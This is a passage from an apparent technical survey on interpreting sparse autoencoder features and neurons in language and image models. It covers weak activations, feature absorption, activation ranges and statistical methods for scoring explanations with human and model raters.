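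The marked token may also not have caused the activation. In the same study, one feature was often active at "and", "our", "in" or "the" in texts about anatomy. More excerpts like these would give the describing model more common words that do little to explain the activation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore trace which earlier tokens contributed through attention and hide the rest of the excerpt.

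Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that promotes words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. Puri and colleagues tested a method that ignores excerpts and describes a feature by the ten words it promotes most strongly. They changed the activations of features and measured how much more often the described concept appeared in the model's output. The lists of promoted words scored 0.29 on this measure, and MaxAct\* scored 0.21. MaxAct\* scored higher on clarity, which measures whether a description can be used to produce texts that activate the feature, with 0.57 against 0.38 for the lists.

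## What the low activations contain

Sampling a feature's whole activation range gives the describing model many weak activations to read. In the bridge example, 6,000 of the 10,000 active excerpts had activations below 3 and showed no clear pattern. Whether an explanation loses anything by leaving out these weak activations depends on what produces them and whether the language model uses them.

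### The shape of the histogram

When about 100 of a sparse autoencoder's 16,000 features are active per token, the average feature is inactive on more than 99 per cent of tokens. On the tokens where a feature is active, weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones.

How much of the bridge feature's activity is weak depends on how we count it. The next table assumes one active token per excerpt, with activations spread evenly within each band.

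| Activation | Share of active tokens | Share of total activation | Share of total squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| 3 to 8 | 36% | 61% | 70% |
| 0 to 3 | 60% | 28% | 11% |

The autoencoder's training penalises squared error, so dropping a low activation adds much less error than dropping a high one. If the feature's direction has length 1, dropping an activation of 2 moves the rebuilt vector by a squared distance of 4, while dropping an activation of 9 moves it by a squared distance of 81. An autoencoder can therefore lose its low activations, even when they are most of its active values, and still rebuild the vectors fairly well.

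The lower end of the histogram also depends on the type of autoencoder. The basic type keeps every positive value, however small. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values at each token. A weak activation in the basic type may be absent in the other two.

### Specificity at each level

Researchers measure specificity as the share of a feature's activations at which the described concept is present. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues measured it in a small one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic script made up 98 per cent of the tokens with activations above 5, and 25 per cent of those on which the feature was barely active.

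Three out of four barely active tokens were therefore not Arabic. But 25 per cent is still about 190 times the base rate of 0.13 per cent, so even the weakest activations carried a lot of information about whether the text was Arabic. A reader who looked at 20 of these tokens would probably still see no pattern worth trusting, because most of them would not be Arabic.

Most concepts are harder to check for than a script. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well excerpts fitted the descriptions of several features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Excerpts with the strongest activations mostly fitted well, and the ratings fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers didn't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful.

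In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly wrote that "small activations don't seem interpretable". They listed this among several flaws that they thought kept sparse autoencoders from finding a model's true concepts. They gave no cut-off for "small" and no figure for how often this holds, so the remark is better treated as experienced researchers' opinion than as a measurement.

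Specificity seems to depend partly on how the autoencoder was trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that detect a word's first letter, which is unambiguous. Autoencoders that allowed few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that allowed many had the reverse. The study didn't break precision down by activation level, but if one autoencoder has many false activations, a sparser one may have fewer, while also missing more of the real cases.

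### Competing accounts of a weak activation

Suppose a feature described as "anger" has an activation of 6.0 at "furious" in the parcel sentence and 0.8 at "late". There are at least four possible explanations for the 0.8, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Account | Source of the 0.8 at "late" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | A strong direction for delay overlaps slightly with the one the feature detects | Remove the delay direction from the vector. The 0.8 should disappear |
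| Faint or related instance | The sentence is a mild complaint at this point | Change the words before "late". "Came inexcusably late" should raise the value, and "came conveniently late" should lower it |
| Second meaning | The feature also stands for lateness | Group the weak excerpts. A description written from half of the lateness group should predict activity in the other half |
| Shared part | Anger and lateness both involve something unwelcome | Write calm texts about leaking roofs and lost keys. They should also produce weak activations |

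Some interference is likely because a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. If 100 unrelated features are each active at 10, their combined effect along another random direction has a standard deviation of 10 × √100 × 0.02, or about 2. Values between 0 and 3 could then easily occur when the concept is absent, but a value of 8 would be very unlikely. This is only a rough estimate, because real directions aren't random and the autoencoder can learn to subtract some of the overlap.

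The first and third accounts are hard to tell apart by reading excerpts, because both would produce a coherent group of texts about delays. They differ in how later layers use the activation. If removing the activation at "late" changes the model's predictions about lateness, the feature has a second meaning for the model. If removing it changes nothing, but removing the delay direction changes those predictions, interference is more likely.

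The fourth account fits a finding that Chanin and colleagues cite. Other researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and the second split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A feature for one of these parts could be weakly active on texts that have little else in common.

A single feature's weak activations may well have several of these causes, so a single explanation for all of them would hide the differences. Applying the tests to each activation in a random sample would give an estimate of the share due to each cause.

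### Meaning by activation range

If a feature or neuron has a second meaning, that meaning may occupy its own range of values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose describing the neurons of language models in this way. A neuron in their study is one entry of the vector that a layer produces, so it can be negative as well as positive. Each text has one label, such as its topic or emotion. For a given neuron and label, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's values on texts with that label, and assign the label the range

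μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

For a bell-shaped distribution, this range covers about 99 per cent of the values, and the distributions were indeed close to bell-shaped.

One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B was mostly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about computer chips. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. Those near the bottom mixed it with sport or world news, such as a gene that lets animals run marathons. A language model identified these themes after being given the topic labels and each group's position in the range, which could have influenced the themes it found.

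Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between labels as limited, but their own figures show that this depends heavily on the model.

| Model and dataset | Pairs of labels overlapping by less than 25% | Pairs overlapping by more than 75% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 kinds of encyclopaedia article | 86% | 4% |
| BERT, emotions | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-2, emotions | 22% | 26% |
| Llama, news topics | 18% | 28% |
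| Llama, emotions | 4% | 42% |

BERT and GPT-2 had been fine-tuned to assign these labels, which favors separate activation ranges for each label. Llama had not, and its ranges for emotions mostly overlap. The evidence for separate ranges is therefore weakest for Llama, the model most like the ones people usually want to explain.

The researchers also tested the ranges by setting neurons to zero. For each label, they chose the neurons with the largest average magnitude on texts with that label, which in Llama were 30 per cent of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. They zeroed these neurons either always or only when their values fell in the label's range, and measured the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on that label and on the others.

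| Llama dataset | Target, always zeroed | Others, always zeroed | Target, range zeroed | Others, range zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The two interventions cause nearly equal losses on the target label because the range covers about 99 per cent of the values on target texts, and both do almost the same thing to those values. The range version can help only by leaving values on other texts unchanged. If another label has the same spread and its mean is one standard deviation away, 93 per cent of its values still fall in the target's range. The share drops to 69 per cent at two standard deviations and 31 per cent at three. That overlap may be why Llama's losses on the other labels were still so large.

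Zeroing fewer of a neuron's values should do less damage, whatever range they fall in. A stronger test would compare the label's range with another range that leaves just as many values unchanged on the other texts. Without that comparison, the results show that leaving some of a neuron's values unchanged helps, but they are only modest evidence that each range has its own meaning.

### Middle and low ranges in image models

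Most of the evidence that the middle of the activation range holds information missing from the top comes from vision models. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticised explaining image neurons from only the top 0.5 per cent of their activations. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five bands. For each band, they searched for the combination of three labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matched the image regions where that band's activations occurred.

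Some bands received only labels such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks received the same kind of label, so La Rosa and colleagues call these bands unspecialised. This is the share of 128 randomly chosen neurons for which each band was unspecialised:

| Network | Band 1 (lowest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no negative activations | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
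| DenseNet161, negative activations allowed | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In DenseNet161, the labels fail in the middle band, which contains the values near zero. The lowest band contains strongly negative values and usually has a specific label. For a neuron whose activations can be negative, "weak" should therefore mean close to zero, and the lowest values are as important to inspect as the highest.

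The labels often changed with the activation level above the unspecialised range. One ResNet18 neuron responded to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation increased. Another responded to a windmill, a closet and an amusement park at different levels, with no obvious connection between them. The researchers judged that about 85 per cent of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31 per cent in earlier work that looked only at the highest activations. They caution that these judgements are subjective. Five labels also give more chances for a mismatch than one.

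A band with an unspecialised label isn't necessarily noise. The search can only use concepts that annotators have marked in the images, so a neuron that responds weakly to something unmarked would also get a default label.

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, set up a test with a known answer. They trained a network to distinguish white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60 per cent of the training images, position matched shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then ranked images by the network's output for "square".

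The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. The researchers also drew six images at random from around the point where the output changes sign. Three weren't squares, but all three were on the left. One was a square on the left, and the other two were squares elsewhere. One possible reason the top images don't show this bias toward the left is that position adds little to the score of a large, clear square, whereas other shapes have to be on the left to score even moderately.

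Six images are a small sample, and the researchers knew which bias to look for. If each third of the picture were equally likely, all three non-squares would be in the left third about one time in 27. O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at other strengths of bias, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Neither vision study shows that the middle range of a language model's features works the same way. The "square" neuron is also a classifier output, so its middle range is where the classifier is uncertain between answers, and a moderate activation of a sparse autoencoder feature doesn't have that meaning. The result is still a good reason to look at the middle range in text, especially when a feature might respond to something that merely appears alongside its concept.

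### Absorption

A feature can be inactive where its concept is clearly present, so even reading every active excerpt can miss part of the concept. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe recognised its first letter.

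A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main feature's typical activation, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this contribution. Zeroing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the spelling information that the narrower feature had taken over.

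The training penalty on activity encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, and the word "short" contains each at strength 1. With two separate features, both have an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder can instead learn one feature for "short" with the direction

(d₁ + d₂)/√2

An activation of √2 rebuilds exactly the same vector, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The general feature can now stay at zero on "short" without losing accuracy, because "short" always starts with S. When two concepts occur independently, a merged feature would be wrong whenever only one of them is present.

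Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a small simulation. They trained an autoencoder with four features on artificial vectors that contained four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second direction occurred only with the first, the feature for the first did not activate if the second was present, and the feature for the second represented both directions.

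"Short" falls in the histogram's zero bar, so neither the top examples nor a sample of the weak ones will include it. A random sample of inactive text is unlikely to help, since most of it has nothing to do with the letter S. To find such gaps, a researcher has to start from the concept. They can collect tokens that labels or a probe identify as positive, find those where the feature is zero, and see which other features are active there.

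Chanin and colleagues used a version of this method to measure how common absorption is. They counted a case only if one other feature had a much larger effect on the spelling than the rest and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained for Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The method can't detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the first letter to the position that produces the answer.

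Their count also leaves out tokens on which the main feature is weakly active and another feature supplies the rest. Such partial absorption would be a fifth account of a weak activation, and it would reverse the usual reading, because the token could be a perfectly clear case of the concept. To test for it, we can add up what all active features contribute along the concept vector v:

Σ fⱼ (dⱼ·v)

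If the total is as high as on ordinary positive tokens, the concept isn't weak on that token, even though the feature's activation is low. A concept vector avoids this problem because it scores the token's whole vector, regardless of how an autoencoder splits it into features.

### Zeroing the weak activations

Whether weak activations matter to the model is a separate question from whether people can interpret them. The direct test is to remove them and see what changes. For a cut-off c, we subtract the contribution of every feature whose activation is below it:

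z′ = z − Σ fⱼ dⱼ, summed over the features with fⱼ < c

We then run the remaining layers on z′ and measure the change in the model's prediction error or in a specific behaviour. Subtracting from the original vector z, instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction, keeps the autoencoder's errors out of the result. We should set the cut-off separately for each feature, for example at a fifth of its highest value, because an activation of 2 can be weak for one feature and strong for another. As a control, we can shift the vector by the same distance in a random direction.

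Templeton and colleagues reported that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing the reconstruction error, which favours ignoring weak values. The bridge example shows how this is possible, since the lowest band has 60 per cent of the active tokens but only 11 per cent of the squared activation. However, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output, because some small changes to a vector affect later layers much more than others.

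La Rosa and colleagues set all activations in one band to zero and counted how often the network's prediction changed, though they studied image models rather than language models.

| Activations set to zero | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Band 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Band 2 | 12.9% |
| Band 3 | 12.3% |
| Band 4 | 11.6% |
| Band 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

They conclude that the whole range affects the network's decisions. Even the lowest band, which almost never had a specific label, changed nearly one prediction in ten. But the top 0.5 per cent changed as many predictions as the whole second band, so a single strong activation probably has a much larger effect than a single weak one. The table doesn't show whether the changed predictions were better or worse. There is also no comparison with random changes of the same size, and some images may have been so close to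 a tie that almost any disturbance would have changed the prediction.

Haider and colleagues ran a small test on language models using two sparse autoencoders. For each kind of encyclopaedia article, they selected the features that were consistently active on it, 81 on average in the smaller autoencoder and 59 in the larger. They then either set these features to zero everywhere or did so only when their activation was in the range typical of that kind of article. In the smaller autoencoder, zeroing them everywhere raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 9.5, while zeroing them only within the range raised it by 1.0. In the larger one, the increases were 6.2 and 0.3, respectively.

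Most of the damage to general text prediction therefore came from activations outside the typical range. General text prediction depends on these features at levels that a description based on one kind of article would leave out. But the experiment doesn't isolate weak activations, because values outside the range can be either higher or lower. A test with a simple cut-off would separate the high values from the low ones.

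Some information that a probe can use may be entirely absent from an autoencoder's activations. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of prompts. Probes trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction did significantly worse than probes trained on the model's original vectors, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

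Removing one weak activation at a time will probably underestimate how much weak activations matter, because small contributions can add up across features. Suppose 60 features are active at 1 on a token and 40 are active at 5. If all their directions are perpendicular, the 60 weak features account for only 60 of the 1,060 units of squared length, or about 6 per cent. But if a later neuron responds to a direction with cosine similarity 0.1 to each weak feature, together they add 60 × 0.1 = 6 to its input, while a single strong feature could add at most 5.

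Small contributions can also add up across tokens. Suppose a feature is active at 0.2 on 199 tokens and at 8 on one. An attention head that attends equally to all 200 receives 0.20 from the weak tokens combined and 0.04 from the strong one. If the head instead puts half its attention on the strong token, it receives 4 from that token and 0.1 from the others combined. A zeroing test should therefore remove the weak values at every token at once. A researcher who finds an effect can then check which attention heads contribute to it.

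## Measuring an explanation across the whole activation range

An explanation written from top examples can fit every strong activation and still be wrong about the weaker ones, as "the Forth Bridge" was for the invented bridge feature. The concept named in the explanation may also be present on many tokens where the feature is inactive. To find either fault, a researcher has to test the explanation on other samples of tokens and score each sample separately.

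### Several scores for one explanation

Take an invented feature and a corpus of one million tokens. Someone has checked every token for the concept that the explanation names.

| Activation | Tokens | Mean activation | Tokens with the concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 10 | 95 | 95% |
| Moderate | 900 | 4 | 630 | 70% |
| Weak | 9,000 | 1 | 1,800 | 20% |
| None | 990,000 | 0 | 1,980 | 0.2% |

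If we treat the feature as a detector of the concept, its precision on the strong tokens is 95 per cent. Over all active tokens, it is 2,525/10,000, or 25 per cent. We can also count each token in proportion to its activation. If the tokens with the concept have the same mean activation as the rest of their band, this gives

(95 × 10 + 630 × 4 + 1,800 × 1) / (100 × 10 + 900 × 4 + 9,000 × 1) = 5,270/13,600 ≈ 39%

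Calculating recall also requires the inactive tokens. The concept is present at 2,525 active tokens and 1,980 inactive ones, so recall is 2,525/4,505, or 56 per cent.

| Score | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, strong tokens | 95% | When the feature is strongly active, is the concept there? |
| Precision, all active tokens | 25% | When the feature is active at all, is the concept there? |
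| Precision, weighted by activation | 39% | How much of the feature's total activation falls on the concept? |
| Recall | 56% | When the concept is there, is the feature active? |

Someone who plans to use the feature as an alarm needs precision and recall at the same cut-off. When an alarm that responds only to strong activations fires, it is right 95 per cent of the time, but it catches only 95 of the 4,505 instances, or 2 per cent. Including the moderate activations lowers precision to 72.5 per cent and raises recall to 16 per cent.

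Papers use different names for these scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the neuron's activity as the truth and the explanation as the prediction, so it uses "recall" for the share of top-activating inputs that contain the concept, here 95 per cent. It describes this as perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations, and points out that inputs outside the top group don't affect the score. An explanation as broad as "text" would therefore get 100 per cent.

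### Where to spend the labels

Computing the activation at every token takes fairly little compute, but a person or a language model has to read each passage to judge whether the concept is present, so the number of labels limits the test. A uniform random sample of the corpus uses those labels inefficiently. Of 1,000 tokens, about 990 would be inactive, nine weakly active and one moderately active, with a 10 per cent chance of getting any strongly active token. The estimate of precision would depend on about ten active tokens and have a standard error of 14 percentage points.

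Since the activations are already known, the researcher can sort the active tokens into bands, or strata, and draw a sample from each. The stratified estimate of precision is

P = Σ Wₕ pₕ, with Wₕ = Nₕ/N

Here pₕ is the share of sampled tokens in band h that have the concept, Nₕ is the number of tokens in the band, and N is the number of active tokens. In the example, this gives 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 25 per cent. Leaving out the weights would give 62 per cent. This is far too high because the strong band would count as much as a weak band 90 times its size. Bands that each hold a tenth of the active tokens have equal weights, so a plain average is correct for them. For the activation-weighted score, Wₕ is the band's share of the total activation, and the bands have to be narrow if the explanation's accuracy changes within them.

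Dividing the labels equally between bands increases the standard error of the overall precision. With 100 labels per band, it is 3.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for 300 tokens drawn uniformly from all the active ones. The uniform sample has a smaller error because more of its labels go to the weak band, which contains most of the active tokens. But only about three of its 300 tokens would be strong, too few to measure the top band separately.

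Importance sampling does without bands. It draws token i with a chosen probability qᵢ and corrects for the choice afterwards:

P = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) cᵢ

The label cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, n is the number of draws, and pᵢ is the probability of drawing the token under uniform sampling. A token that is three times as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling therefore gets a weight of one third.

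Suppose we draw 300 active tokens in proportion to their activation. About 22 will be strong, 79 moderate and 199 weak. The share of these tokens with the concept estimates the activation-weighted precision, which is 39 per cent. To estimate the unweighted precision, 25 per cent, from the same sample, we multiply each label by pᵢ/qᵢ, which is 1.36 divided by the token's activation. The standard errors are 2.8 points for the weighted estimate and 2.6 for the unweighted one, so one sample is enough for both. A uniform sample of 300 active tokens would give a standard error of 4.2 points for the weighted estimate.

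Real activations can be much closer to zero than those in the example. A token with an activation of 0.01 would have a weight of 136, and a single one could ruin the estimate. The usual protection is to mix in some uniform sampling:

q = (1 − γ)q₀ + γp

where q₀ is the original choice of probabilities. The weight p/q can then never exceed 1/γ, which is 5 if a fifth of the sampling is uniform.

Recall is harder to estimate because the missed instances are scattered among 990,000 inactive tokens. A uniform sample of 1,000 of these tokens would contain about two missed instances. That would give an estimate of 1,980 missed instances in total, with a standard error of about 1,400, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 81 per cent. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 50,000 labels.

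A classifier that takes little compute can help find the missed instances. Suppose it picks out 10,000 inactive tokens that contain 1,900 of the 1,980 instances. If we divide 1,000 labels optimally between these tokens and the rest, the standard error falls to about 400. If the 10,000 tokens contain only 1,500 of the instances, the error is about 800, and nearly all of it comes from the 480 instances that the classifier left out. Leaving the other 980,000 tokens unlabelled would hide this error, because the estimate would omit those 480 instances.

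### Human ratings of neurons in image models

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, put importance sampling to work in a study with paid raters. They evaluated explanations of neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, on a collection of 50,000 images. Their score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over all the images:

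ρ = average of (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (σₐ σ_c)

where σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations. The score falls if the neuron is active without the concept and also if the concept is present without the neuron. The invented feature above has a correlation of about 0.43, if every token has its band's mean activation. A single number like this is convenient for ranking explanations, but it doesn't tell a reader whether the problem lies in precision or recall.

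Labelling all 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that sampling gives the estimate with the least variance when each image's probability of being drawn is proportional to the size of its term in the average, but computing these probabilities requires the labels that the study is meant to collect. They therefore guessed the labels with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and drew images in proportion to the size of the guessed terms, with one-fifth uniform sampling mixed in. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

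The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The researchers grouped neurons by SigLIP's area under the ROC curve for detecting the concept, then compared the average relative error in the correlation across these groups, using 180 images per neuron.

| SigLIP's area under the curve | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
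| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

In the study, a poor guess did no harm but gave almost no benefit. When no suitable model is available, the activations alone can guide the sampling. The best version tested drew images with probability roughly proportional to the squared distance between their activation and the mean. This worked less well than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling, and it would apply directly to features in language models.

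### Correcting for careless raters

The rest of the saving came from how the researchers combined the ratings. Labelling errors distort the correlation more when a concept is rare. If a rater mislabelled 1 per cent of the tokens in the invented corpus, there would be about 10,000 false instances of the concept and only 4,460 real ones, and the correlation would drop from 0.43 to 0.24. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their raters, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23 per cent of the time.

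A majority vote treats two yeses out of three as a yes. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings and a prior probability. With a prior of 5 per cent and the same error rate for every rater, the results are:

| Ratings | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 1 | 66% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 1 | 15% |
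| 1 yes, 2 no | 0 | 2% |
| 3 no | 0 | 0.1% |

When a concept is rare, two careless raters who both report seeing it are still more likely to be wrong than right. SigLIP can also supply a separate prior for each image. If that prior is 50 per cent, two yeses from three raters give a 77 per cent probability that the concept is present. Combining ratings this way reduced the number of raters needed per image by a factor of about three, and the two methods together reduced the cost by a factor of about 40.

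The main study covered 100 neurons in each classifier and five ways of producing explanations, which gave 1,000 pairs of neuron and explanation. Three people rated 180 images for each pair, at a total cost of $2,160. The researchers estimate that uniform sampling with majority voting would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. A first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated much larger savings, with a cost of $720 instead of $108,000. It attributed a 30-fold reduction to sampling and a further fivefold reduction to combining ratings. That version estimated the raters' error rate at 13 per cent from five neurons. The later version tested ten neurons and found the raters less reliable, so its figures are preferable.

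These are the average correlations, first with the fixed prior of 5 per cent and then with SigLIP's.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, fixed prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
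| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations ranked first, and the researchers think this is probably because it is the only one of the methods compared that tries to explain the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models and focus on highly activating images, which often made their explanations too specific.

The SigLIP columns may overstate the lead of Linear Explanations, because the tested version learns from labels that SigLIP produces and a prior from SigLIP may repeat the same mistakes. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either classifier, though it still does significantly better than the two methods that use language models. All the correlations are also low, partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things and probably also because the raters disagreed. On a scale where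 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a smaller test.

None of this shows how explanations of text features would rank. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that methods based on top examples might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because those features are more likely to have a single meaning.

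### Writing new texts that should activate the feature

The recall of 56 per cent in the invented example has two possible causes. The explanation may be too broad, covering instances the feature doesn't represent. Or the feature may be inactive on texts just like those that activate it, for example because of absorption. Counting missed instances can't distinguish between these causes, because the explanation determines what counts as an instance.

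Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a feature's sensitivity without using an explanation. For each feature, they collect 15 short snippets in which it is active, ten from its highest activations and five from a sample that favors stronger activations. A language model then writes ten new texts like the snippets, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of those texts that activate it. In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested neurons on texts written from explanations of those neurons, which judges the explanation and the neuron together. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to their prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

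Tian and colleagues tested an autoencoder with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of one feature's sensitivity. But if the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would score 0.5 or less about once in 600 tries, so chance explains few of the 82. Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The 82 are 6 per cent of these 1,347 features, which is enough to matter to someone relying on one particular feature to detect harmful requests.

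A low score could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, people compared new texts with a feature's real snippets without knowing whether each new text was generated or real. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83 per cent of other real snippets. Only one of the 62 generated texts seemed unrelated. The check included only features with high interpretability scores.

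Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline with size also appeared in seven types of autoencoder. Absorption, which is more common in wider autoencoders, could explain the decline, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 snippets in two million tokens, and features that became inactive in more than a tenth of their snippets when the surrounding text was cut to ten tokens on each side. This removed 51 per cent of the features in the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79 per cent in the largest. Rare features and features that depend on distant context may well be less sensitive than the features that remained. The test also counts any activation above zero as a success, and takes most of its snippets from the top of the range. It therefore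 measures how reliably a feature responds to texts like its strongest examples, but gives little evidence about what its weak activations mean.

### Spotting the intruder at each level

Weak activations can also be tested without an explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) divide a feature's activations into tenths by strength. They show a judge five excerpts, four from the same tenth and one in which the feature is inactive, and the judge has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

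The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of autoencoders trained on a small language model. They were right 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent on the strongest activations. Language models acting as judges also did worse on weaker activations, but they stayed clearly above chance even in the lowest tenth, where their accuracy on the most interpretable features was still above 75 per cent. Accuracy would probably be lower if weak activations were only interference, but a judge can pass the test by noticing a loose resemblance between the four excerpts that no short explanation would capture.

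Paulo and Belrose then used an intruder that also activated the feature, but at a different strength. When four excerpts came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom, the judge found it 51 per cent of the time. When the four excerpts were weak and the intruder was strong, accuracy was about 13 per cent, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong excerpt looked like the clearest example of whatever the weak ones had in common, so the judge picked one of the vaguer excerpts. If a feature measured only the degree of one quality, both versions should have been about equally hard.

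The intruder test measures precision better than recall. The inactive excerpts come from texts that activate other features, and few are likely to contain the concept, so a feature that misses half the instances of its concept could still get a perfect score.

### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

A more demanding test replaces the features' real activations inside the model with activations predicted from the explanations. As in simulation scoring, a person or a language model makes the predictions, but here for every feature. The researcher rebuilds each token's vector from the predicted activations, runs the remaining layers on the result and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. If the explanations captured everything the model needs from the features, the model would predict the text almost as well. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work from 2025 and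 report "mostly negative results".

Errors that seem minor when one feature is scored alone can become serious when all the features are predicted together. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 features, 100 of which are active at a typical token. If the predictions wrongly activate just 1 per cent of the inactive features, that token gets 159 false activations, more than the number of real ones. Predictions can also miss a large share of the real activation. Someone who applied the invented explanation perfectly would still predict zero at the 7,475 active tokens without the concept, and these tokens account for 61 per cent of the feature's total activation.

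A poor result may mean that the explanation is incomplete, that the predictor misapplied a good explanation, or that the autoencoder lost information. Running the model on the autoencoder's output with the real activations shows how much damage the autoencoder does on its own. To find which part of the range the explanations fail to cover, a researcher could replace the real activations with predicted ones, one band at a time. If the replacement does little damage in the strong band and a lot in the weak band, the explanations describe the top examples well but leave out something the model uses.
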